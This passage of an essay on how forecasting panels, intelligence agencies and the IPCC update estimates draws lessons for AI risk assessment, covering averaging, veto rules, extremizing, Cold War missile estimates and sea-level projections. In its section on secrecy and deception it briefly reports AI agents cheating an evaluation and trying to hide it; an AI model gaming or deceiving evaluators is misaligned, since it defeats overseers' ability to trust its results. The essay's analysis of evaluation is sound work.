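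Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether the regression could have improved the forecasts at the time, using only the data then available. The correction would have increased the average forecast's squared errors by 25% for unemployment but reduced them by 20% for the US central bank's main interest rate. Eva and Winkler suspect that it worked for interest rates because rates fell for decades and forecasters kept underestimating the fall. A fixed gain falls behind a steady trend in the same way, so the correction might work better for AI capabilities than for unemployment, at least while progress remains steady.

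These objections weaken claims about exactly how slowly consensus forecasts update, but they don't affect the arithmetic of averaging, which requires only that members hold different evidence and sensibly discount it. Eva and Winkler also found reliable evidence that individual forecasts scatter too widely around the average. This would be expected if forecasters relied too heavily on their own evidence, although competition between them could also explain it.

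### Voting rules and vetoes

A survey average can be published even if some of the economists surveyed object to it. A panel has to agree on a text, which takes time, and its rule for reaching agreement can slow it further.

Suppose a panel of five put a risk at 10% in its last report. After an alarming incident, the members privately put it at 12%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%. Later, reassuring evidence lowers these to 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 15%. Each member will accept any change that doesn't go past their own view, and the panel moves its published figure as far as the rule allows.

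| Members who must agree to a change | Published after the alarming evidence | Published after the reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 25% | 8% |
| Four of five | 20% | 10% |
| All five | 12% | 12% |

When a panel must agree unanimously, its least persuaded member decides how far its shared judgement moves. For example, when the members' average estimate rises to 26%, the panel reports 12%. When the average then falls to 9%, the panel still reports 12%, because the member at 15% won't accept a cut. Adding members makes this worse, since a larger group is more likely to include someone whom the evidence hasn't moved.

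Requiring unanimity therefore slows changes in the panel's judgement but doesn't always make that judgement mild. It biases the judgement if the veto works in only one direction, for example if one objection can delete a warning but no objection can delete a reassurance.

A unanimity rule can even make a group act too readily. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who realise that their own vote matters only if everybody else has voted to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that the others must have seen good evidence of guilt. In this model, requiring unanimity can increase the number of innocent people convicted.

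Neither of the two international AI bodies requires unanimity, so both are probably closer to a group that needs four of five members to agree than to one that needs all five. However, a chair who wants to avoid a public split may give a determined objector more influence than the rules do.

### Previous text, blame and standards of proof

A panel that publishes regularly starts each report from the previous one. Reviewers are more likely to ask why a sentence has changed than why one has stayed the same. Suppose the members' average view has moved 40% of the way from the previous report's position to the one the evidence supports. If the writers then move the text only halfway to that average, the report moves 20% of the way.

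Economists protect their old forecasts in a similar way. Bürgi and Ortiz found that when forecasters raise their prediction for the current quarter, they tend to lower the one for three quarters ahead, which keeps the annual outlook steady. This habit accounts for 40% to 80% of the overreaction they measured in individuals, because forecasters have to shift the quarterly figures to keep the annual one steady. They may do this to protect their reputations or to avoid redoing the whole analysis. A panel assessing AI risk could similarly add new incidents to its chapters while leaving the executive summary unchanged.

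Blame affects what an institution will say even after its members have changed their minds. Let F be the blame for a false alarm, M the blame for missing a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. An institution that wants to minimise expected blame should issue a warning if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm brings four times as much blame as a miss, an institution trying to minimise blame will warn only when it thinks the danger is more than 80% likely to be real. Suppose its estimate starts at 10% and it receives independent findings, each four times as likely if the danger is real. Its estimate rises to 31%, 64% and then 88%, so it warns only after the third finding. If a miss brings four times as much blame as a false alarm, the threshold is 20% and it warns after the first finding.

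An institution that is blamed more for one kind of error than the other will be biased in one direction rather than slow in both. If missed dangers bring more blame than false alarms, it will be quick to warn and reluctant to withdraw the warning. The reverse holds if false alarms bring more blame. In economic forecasts, this motive should produce a lasting average error in one direction. Bordalo and colleagues found no such error for most variables, so blame probably isn't the main reason those forecasts update slowly.

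A high standard of proof can make an institution ignore evidence that would be convincing when combined. Suppose three independent studies of equal size each find signs of a danger, and each result would have a 10% chance of arising by luck if there were no danger. None meets the usual scientific standard of 5%, so a panel that judges them one at a time will report that nobody has demonstrated the danger. Yet if there were no danger, combined results this strong would arise by luck only about 1.3% of the time. Scientists' norms of restraint, which have mattered a lot in climate assessments, can raise the standard further.

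A panel's report will lean mild if the panel demands proof of danger, and severe if it demands proof of safety. Some AI companies applied the second standard in 2025, when they added safeguards because they couldn't rule out biological misuse.

### How individuals respond to evidence

The panel example assumed members who follow Bayes' rule, but experiments since the 1960s have found that people often don't. The psychologist Ward Edwards described experiments with bags of poker chips in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

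Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The answer is 97%. Most people say between 70% and 80%, and 70% would be right if there had been one extra red chip. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

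Twelve chips are strong evidence, though, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suggest that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is and treat it as closer to average strength than it is. In an extreme case, a panel member would treat every finding as if it multiplied the odds by 4. Starting from 10%, this person would always move to 31%. An anecdote that multiplies the odds by 1.2 justifies only 12%, while an experiment that multiplies them by 30 justifies 77%.

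Company sales forecasts seem to show the opposite. According to *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), forecasters underreacted when their revisions were small or moderate and overreacted when they were very large. But a large revision doesn't prove the evidence was strong, because someone who overreacts to a weak signal also makes one. The two findings may therefore be compatible.

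If members overreact to anecdotes and underreact to strong experiments, a consensus process will help with the first problem and worsen the second.

### Does consensus filter out overreaction?

Defenders of consensus can reply that a slow group is better than individuals who overreact. We can check this with the 25-member panel. The table gives the expected squared error of each estimate, scaled so that the old estimate has an error of 1. Rational members move 40% of the way to their evidence, and overreacting members move 60%.

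| Estimate | Members' errors are independent | All members saw the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One rational member | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One overreacting member | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of 25 rational members | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Average of 25 overreacting members | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| All the evidence, pooled correctly | 0.06 | 0.60 |

When members' errors are independent, the average is slow to change but far more accurate than a typical member, as its defenders claim. The overreacting panel does better than the rational one because its members' overreaction offsets some of the lag from averaging. Training them to be more careful would make the panel's average less accurate, unless they also learned to pool their evidence.

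Averaging members' views filters out nothing when everyone has seen the same evidence. If one frightening news story leads all 25 members to raise their risk estimates too far, the average rises just as much. AI panels are vulnerable to this because their members read so much of the same material.

Consensus forecasts sometimes overreact. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) found that average forecasts of US economic output overreacted twelve quarters after news about oil supply. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier work in which rises in the average forecast of companies' long-term profits tended to come before disappointing results.

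### When to make an averaged probability more extreme

If averaging moves a group too little, somebody could push the average further, which forecasters call extremizing. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information, even if each forecaster has used their own share perfectly. They recommend moving the average further from what people would predict without any of the new evidence.

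For probabilities, one way of doing this is

adjusted odds = starting odds × (average odds / starting odds)^d

where d sets the strength of the push, and 1 leaves the average alone. Suppose three members start at 10%, and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Each now says 31%, and so does their average. Their evidence is independent, so the right d is 3, which gives odds of 64 to 9, or 88%. If all three had read the same study, the right d would be 1 and the answer would stay at 31%. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, gives the same advice for reading briefings: a group should be more confident than its members only if they bring different evidence.

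The usual version of extremizing raises the average odds to the power d without adjusting for the starting odds. This pushes every probability away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. With a d of 2, 80% becomes 94%, which may be an improvement if 50% was a sensible starting point. But 31% becomes 16%, even though all three members have just found evidence that the risk is higher. Many severe AI risks start with a low probability, so the usual formula could produce a reassuring estimate when the members' evidence justifies a warning.

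Extremizing also assumes that the members have judged their own evidence well. If each of the three findings should have multiplied the odds by only 2, the correct answer is 47%, but a d of 3 would still give 88%. If all three members also relied on the same finding, the correct answer would be 18%, and the average of 31% would already be too high. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore examines when organisations should make an average less extreme instead.

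*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that extremizing works well on geopolitical questions, but objects that somebody has to choose d. In the three-member example, setting d to 1, 2 or 3 gives 31%, 64% or 88%. Forecasting tournaments can set d by checking which value worked on hundreds of resolved questions. An AI panel has no such record for catastrophes, so it would have to find out which evidence each member relied on, and once it knew that, it could pool the evidence instead.

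## How quickly have intelligence estimates changed?

Testing for slow updating requires a series of numerical estimates on the same question and, ideally, a later count to check them against. American intelligence agencies produced several such series during the Cold War, when they repeatedly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had and would build. The CIA has since declassified many of the figures. Like an AI risk panel, the agencies had to agree on a text about a danger they could only partly observe.

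### How agencies write an estimate, and how they dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a question that matters to the president and other senior officials. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the agencies produce one. A senior official or Congress requests it, or the National Intelligence Council, the office in charge of estimates, starts one itself. One or two of the council's officers write the terms of reference, and an analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes a draft. Each agency reviews the draft separately. Agency representatives then review it together line by line, which can take several rounds of several days each, and the heads of the agencies approve the result. If new information arrives later, the council can issue a "memorandum to holders", which revises the estimate without redoing the whole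 analysis.

An agency that disagrees with an estimate can't block it but may record a dissent, traditionally in a footnote, so readers can see how far the agencies disagree. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents, includes a history of an August 1960 missile estimate that had 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's director expected about 400 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The Soviet Union turned out to have 91, fewer than any of them had expected.

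### Medium-range missiles

From 1960 the agencies tried to predict how many launchers the Soviet Union would deploy for its medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which were aimed at Europe and Asia. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the historian Raymond Garthoff, gives the successive estimates. The number of launchers eventually reached 709.

| Date of estimate | Expected launchers | Midpoint | Share of the remaining gap closed |
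|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 250 | 250 | |
| December 1960 | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 287.5 | 8% |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 400 | 27% |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 600 | 65% |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | 725 | 115% |

In September 1961, for example, the midpoint rose by 112.5. It needed to rise by 421.5 to reach 709, so the revision closed 27% of the gap. The last revision went slightly too far.

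All four changes were upward, but a run that short could be chance. Comparing the forecasts with what the agencies believed the Soviet Union had already built is more informative. In June 1961 they put the existing force at 225 launchers and expected only 50 to 75 more by 1965 or 1966. By March 1963 about 600 launchers were complete and another 75 were under construction, so the estimate required little forecasting. For three years the agencies had expected construction to stop soon, and they raised the total as it continued.

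The shares in the table may exaggerate how slowly the estimates changed, because Soviet leaders may not have settled on a force of about 700 by 1960. If they hadn't, analysts can't be blamed for missing that decision.

Still, Garthoff argues that the main problem was the agencies' mistaken idea of how many missiles Soviet planners thought they needed, rather than missing data. American estimators cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, and regarded forces aimed at Europe and Asia as "peripheral". Soviet leaders, who had American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders, did not see their own regional forces that way. As late as October 1963, the agencies admitted in an estimate that they had "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale". They had already made the same mistake with medium bombers. Between 1954 and early 1957 they expected the bomber force to level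 off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

A wrong assumption of this kind slows updating even if the estimator reasons correctly from it. Someone who is sure the Soviet Union needs only 250 launchers will treat each new construction site as one of the last and barely raise the estimate. Collecting more photographs helps less than asking what would have to be true for construction to continue.

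The agencies repeated the pattern with intercontinental missiles later in the 1960s. Their counts of existing missiles were accurate, but their long-range forecasts were too low. They assumed the Soviet Union wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" and wouldn't try to match American numbers.

| Year of estimate | Expected intercontinental missile launchers | Forecast for |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 500–1,000 | 1975 |
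| 1966 | 800–1,200 | 1976 |
| 1967 | 1,000–1,500 | 1977 |
| 1968 | 1,100–1,500 | 1978 |

The Soviet Union had 1,601 by 1975, and would perhaps have built more without an arms control agreement. In 1964 the estimators had written that they didn't expect it to seek equality with the United States. They updated their count every year, but didn't drop this view until 1969.

Some estimates hardly changed. By later CIA calculations, the Soviet armed forces grew from under 4 million people in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to about 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the forces numbered 3.6 million. The American estimate at the time was 4.3 million. The CIA pressed the US military services to justify their numbers in detail, and in many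 cases they couldn't. By May, about four months after the announcement, all the agencies agreed that Khrushchev was roughly right.

### The missile gap

The agencies expected too few medium-range missiles but far too many intercontinental ones. Until early 1957 they predicted that the first intercontinental missile would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the agencies brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles.

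| Date of estimate | Intercontinental missiles expected in mid-1961 | How many times too high |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Up to 125 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 35 to 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 13 to 25 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (already in place) | 3 to 6 |

The first large cut in estimates of the missile gap came before there were any satellite photographs, although people often credit the photographs with ending the gap. In November 1958 a CIA panel of engineers and military officers expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. By August 1959 it had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, and the next estimate was much lower.

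A change of method may explain part of that cut. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, insisted that new evidence mattered too. Senators questioned him for an afternoon about why the "yardstick" had changed. A large revision can look like manipulation even when it makes an estimate more accurate, which gives institutions another reason to prefer small revisions.

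Satellite photographs completed the correction of earlier estimates. The first successful satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union. By the summer of 1961, the satellite photographs and reports from the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky showed that the Soviet Union had deployed very few missiles.

How fast the correction looks depends on the scale. Between February 1960 and June 1961, the midpoint of the forecast fell from 170 missiles to 75, which closed 57% of the gap to the true figure of four. But the forecast was still about 19 times the true figure, down from 43 times. On a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, the revision closed only 22% of the gap. An analyst studying AI capabilities, which often grow by doublings, would face the same choice of scale.

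Some of the slowness was reasonable, because the agencies were trying to prove that something didn't exist, and before the satellites, large parts of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. Suppose an estimator thinks a large missile force is 50% likely to exist, and that a search would have a 60% chance of finding it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a large force should fall to 29%. For it to fall to 5%, the search would need a 95% chance of finding the force.

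But the lack of evidence was becoming hard to explain. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and had confirmed only the test centre. One analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. The agencies also disagreed about why Soviet tests had paused in 1958–59. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile was ready and the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

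The initial jump may have been only partly an overreaction to Sputnik. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. American targeting studies suggested that a Soviet attack would need about 500 bombers, and the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to build roughly that many. CIA economists undermined the forecast when they worked out from aircraft tail numbers that the factory was making bombers in batches of five instead of ten. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) and kept the 500. If he is right, the jump looked like a dramatic response to new evidence but also preserved an old belief about Soviet aims.

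The agencies published forecasts for both kinds of missile in the same documents. In June 1961 they expected about 19 times too many intercontinental missiles and fewer than half the eventual number of medium-range launchers. Their errors therefore didn't come from a general tendency to exaggerate, although Garthoff says that estimators often leaned towards the worst case because they thought it safer. In September they closed 81% of the remaining gap for intercontinental missiles and 27% for medium-range ones. Photographs could show how many intercontinental missiles were in place, but not how many medium-range launchers Soviet leaders wanted.

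Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would gain most from a large Soviet threat, put the Soviet force in mid-1961 at 120 or more. The Army and Navy gave the most accurate figure, "a few", in a dissenting footnote. Readers at the time could not easily tell that it was the most accurate, because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had reason to prefer a low number.

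### How accurate are ordinary intelligence forecasts?

Historians write about the missile estimates because those estimates were badly wrong. To learn how well analysts usually do, a researcher has to collect every forecast from one office, including the routine ones. Mandel and Barnes did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) for a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Its 15 analysts had attached probabilities to forecasts in internal versions of their reports, for example a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Mandel and Barnes took forecasts from reports dated March 2005 to December 2011, and outside experts checked them against what had happened. This left 1,514 forecasts after Mandel and Barnes removed those with ambiguous outcomes and a few others.

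The analysts did well. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%, though they answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Mandel and Barnes also measured calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For a well-calibrated analyst, events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. The Canadian forecasts differed from this standard by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because the analysts were underconfident, keeping their probabilities too close to 50%.

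Mandel and Barnes could largely remove this error with the usual extremizing formula, raising the odds to the power 2.2. After rounding to the unit's scale, 75% became 90%, 25% became 10%, and the average miscalibration fell to about 5 points. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. It could erase a warning of a rare disaster, since the formula turns 10% into 0.8%, which would round to zero on the unit's scale.

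An analyst can be underconfident and still update quickly. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 90% for two months and then 10% for the next two. The table compares an underconfident analyst who responds immediately with a slow one who moves halfway to the supported probability each month.

| Month | What the evidence supports | Underconfident analyst | Slow analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 90% |
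| 2 | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | 30% |

An underconfident analyst revises forecasts on time but always keeps them too close to 50%, while a slow analyst starts with the right confidence and then revises too late. Researchers need repeated forecasts of the same event to tell the two apart. Mandel and Barnes didn't measure revisions, and they counted only the first instance of any judgement repeated within a report.

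People who start at 50% and move too little with each piece of evidence, as in Edwards's poker-chip experiments, will end up underconfident. But Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are underconfident because of a professional norm of caution, since their underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Analysts have to defend such forecasts to sceptical managers and officials.

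In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence. They also note that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so it is hard to say whether Canada's analysts are typical.

### Iraq, Iran and the cost of changing course

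Agencies can also do harm by publishing a confident judgement before they have checked it properly. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published an estimate supporting the government's claim that Iraq had rebuilt substantial programmes for weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American and allied forces found no such weapons. A presidential commission said the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on the subject. A Senate committee accused the CIA's leaders of groupthink, not encouraging analysts to challenge their assumptions, and failing to tell policymakers how weak the information was.

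Haste makes such faults worse, because reviewers have less time to trace each claim to its source. But more time wouldn't necessarily have fixed them. In the 1960s the agencies kept their assumptions about Soviet missiles even though they had years to question them.

The intelligence agencies delayed their 2007 estimate on Iran and then reversed their earlier judgment. In 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), they had judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They reached much the same judgment in a nearly final draft in June 2007. But significant new information had begun to arrive that year, and the National Intelligence Council postponed the estimate to evaluate it, despite complaints from the people waiting for the estimate. Analysts rechecked old evidence against the new information, considered whether Iran had planted that information,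 and wrote an annex on other possible explanations.

On 27 November the heads of the agencies approved a very different estimate. In its first sentence, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They also judged with "moderate-to-high confidence" that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing such weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Senior officials were still repeating the main findings in early 2012.

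The agencies reversed the June draft's conclusion in under six months, which is quick for a process that requires line-by-line agreement. But they announced the halt four years after it happened. Most of that delay came from missing information, so weighing the evidence differently would not have prevented it. Their high confidence in 2005 is harder to defend, since by their own later account Iran had stopped the programme two years earlier.

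Many people overreacted to the revision. By "nuclear weapons programme" the agencies meant work on weapon design and secret enrichment of uranium. Iran's declared enrichment continued, and the agencies hadn't changed their view of when it could produce enough material for a bomb, the step that would determine the timing. They led with the halt partly because new rules required them to highlight changed judgements. They had written for officials who knew the subject, but when President George W. Bush released the main findings, the first sentence dominated the public debate. Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded. An institution can revise one part of its assessment by the right amount and still leave readers with a less accurate view of the overall danger.

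Bush also wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq. Mandel and Barnes mention what psychologists call "accountability ping-pong," in which an agency criticized for one type of error becomes more willing to make the other. The later record on Iran counts against this explanation, but the Soviet estimates fit it better. Garthoff says the low missile forecasts of the 1960s increased alarm in the 1970s. In 1976 the CIA's director allowed an outside group with hard-line views, known as Team B, to write a rival estimate from the same data. Team B predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235, and Garthoff finds that nearly all of its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

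### Experiments with Bayes' rule

Analysts who give evidence too much or too little weight could be asked to state the weights and use Bayes' rule to combine them. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a method in which an analyst judges how much more likely a troop movement is if war is imminent than if it is not, and a machine does the arithmetic.

The CIA tried this in September 1969, when some officers feared that the Soviet Union would attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six analysts' initial estimates of the probability of an attack ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week, the analysts gave a new estimate by intuition. They also listed the week's relevant events, such as the Soviet Union not calling up its reserves, and judged how likely each event was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. Fisk's team combined these judgements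 using Bayes' rule.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of war was always lower than the intuitive one, so it was closer to what happened, since no attack came. Both series started from the same number, so these five had lowered their intuitive estimates by less than their own weights implied. They may have underreacted to reassuring news, or the calculated estimates may have fallen too far because related events were counted twice. Fisk says independence was sometimes hard to achieve.

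One question isn't enough to show which method is better, because any method that gave lower probabilities of war would have looked good in a month without one. Fisk doesn't claim that Bayes' rule gives better forecasts in general. The clearer benefit was that analysts could see why they disagreed. For example, one thought a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier was irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that there would be no war.

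The CIA later used the method in regular reports on possible wars in Vietnam, on the Soviet–Chinese border and in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example in which an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of "war and scarcity". The analyst thinks this remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, so the probability rises to 12%.

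That is a sensibly small response to weak evidence, but ten independent remarks of the same strength would raise the probability to about 48%. If all ten reflected one government campaign to prepare the public for spending cuts, they would justify little more than the first did. Analysts who submitted only items that seemed related to war might also leave out quiet days, which are evidence of peace. The formula didn't remove human judgement either. Schweitzer noticed a slight tendency for analysts to want to manipulate the results if they disliked where their numbers were heading. The reports required contributions from several analysts and were at least three days old when readers received them.

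### Secrecy, deception and rivals who react

American analysts' slow updating is easier to excuse because Soviet secrecy forced them to infer the size of the missile force from test flights, factory floor space and a few spies. Researchers can run many AI models themselves and repeat each other's tests, so a panel on AI risk has less excuse for waiting years to confirm what existing systems can do. Its position is more like the analysts' when the evidence is in unreleased models and companies' internal logs, which outsiders see only with permission.

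Deception can also justify a lower gain, because evidence that an opponent may have planted deserves less weight. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, though he was bluffing about the strength of the force. In 2007 they worried instead that Iran might be feeding them reassuring lies. AI companies can have reasons to mislead in either direction, since they may want to impress investors with a model's abilities and reassure regulators about its dangers. AI systems can also mislead evaluators, as OpenAI's agents did when they cheated one and tried to hide it.

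A rival government also reacts to being assessed. Garthoff criticises American estimators for treating the Soviet threat as fixed, when American policy, which their estimates influenced, helped to shape it. If an exaggerated estimate leads one country to build more missiles, its rival may do the same, and the estimate will then seem right. By contrast, if a company responds to a warning about AI by adding safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the warning may look like a false alarm. But a warning that a rival country is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI may lead a government to speed up its own programme, as the United States did with its missiles after Sputnik.

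## How quickly have climate assessments changed, and do they understate risk?

Climate scientists publish their evidence, and anyone can later compare their projections with measurements, whereas American agencies had to guess at what the Soviet government was hiding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews climate research for governments, has completed six full assessments since 1990, so its record is much longer than any AI panel's. Some critics say the IPCC exaggerates the danger, and others say it understates it.

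### How the IPCC produces a report

In each cycle, volunteer scientists write three main IPCC reports, one on physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. Hicks and Ward's *IPCC report writing process* counts 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 physical science report. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final one, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

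The IPCC tells researchers that a paper counts only if a journal has accepted it by a set date. For the latest physical science report that date was 31 January 2021, and the report came out about six months later, on 9 August. Most of the delay comes from the wait for the next physical science report, which is unlikely to appear before spring 2028. By then the evidence in the current one will be more than seven years old. Special reports on single topics and annual updates of a few key indicators fill part of the gap.

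Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes this from "acceptance" of the full report, which involves no line-by-line discussion. Authors attend the approval session to make sure changes to the summary agree with the chapters. Governments decide by consensus, so a determined minority can delay agreement on a sentence.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that eight summaries each grew by between 17% and 53% during government review. In the one summary traced in full, a 2014 summary on impacts, the authors had made 598 of the 886 revisions before the governments met, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. Politically sensitive passages were cut from the 2014 summary on reducing emissions. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677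 words to 233, and charts that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* reports that fossil-fuel-producing countries secured the removal of references to the need to phase out fossil fuels during approval of the sixth assessment. These deletions mostly concern who should act and how, so they don't show that governments water down the description of the danger.

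Governments also control the calendar. A full cycle takes about six and a half years, and governments used to agree the dates with little difficulty. By the end of a meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026, they had failed six times in a row to agree dates for the seventh assessment (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Some want all three reports out in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change, while others want more time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, with approval dates running from April 2028 to July 2029. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

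There are substantive arguments for going slower, though some observers also suspect obstruction. Kenya called a slower timeline a "great equaliser", because authors and officials in poorer countries struggle to keep up with overlapping reviews. One participant, quoted by the Third World Network, complained that researchers would have just over three years between the planning of the report and the evidence cut-off, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 years in the previous two cycles. On this view, a faster report would rest on less research, and a larger share of it would come from rich countries.

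A cycle this long does little harm when the subject hardly changes. But the AI task lengths in the earlier example double every six months, so they would grow about 8,000-fold between reports.

### Sea-level rise by 2100

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms, because glaciers melt, and because the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice. An ice sheet can melt at its surface or flow into the sea, and the flow is much harder to predict. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, trace the IPCC's projections up to 2013. The 2021 range in the table comes from Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

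| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Assumed the big ice sheets would stay stable |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 m | Lowered the projected temperatures |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Left out changes in West Antarctic ice flow, thinking major loss very unlikely this century |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Left out any future speeding-up of ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Included some faster ice flow |
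| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | Added separate, low-confidence figures for more extreme ice loss |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. The first three give the extremes across all emissions scenarios, the 2007 range leaves out the top and bottom 5%, and the last two are "likely" ranges, which the reports give at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. The end dates differ too. The 2013 range is an average for 2081–2100. For 2100 itself, the upper figure was 0.98 m, which the 2021 report barely raised.

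Even so, the upper figure fell for 17 years and then recovered to somewhere between its 1990 and 1996 values. Garner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 studies published since 1983. In the 1980s, studies that gave several estimates had upper projections of 1.3 to 1.8 m. By 2007 these had fallen to between 0.6 and 0.9 m, and since 2013 they have spread out to between 0.5 and 2.5 m. Garner and colleagues suggest that this may be "negative learning", in which new technical information temporarily leads scientists away from the right answer. If so, a panel that followed the literature perfectly would have made the same error.

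The 2007 report is the most disputed. In the decade before it, observers saw parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC assumed that ice flow would continue at roughly its recent rate, published a range of 0.18–0.59 m for sea-level rise, and explained in the text what the range omitted. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes three other options it had: use the faulty models and add a warning, present several rough estimates side by side, or publish a figure without the uncertain ice flow and call it a probable minimum.

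Several of those authors later told Brysse's team that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Research on rough ways of estimating the missing part was just emerging and came too late for the evidence cut-off, although the writing team had seen some of it. Soon after the report came out, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Leaving a poorly understood process out of a sum has the same effect on the total as estimating that the process will add nothing. The caveat doesn't fix this because caveats tend to be left out when headline numbers are reported, as Garner and colleagues note.

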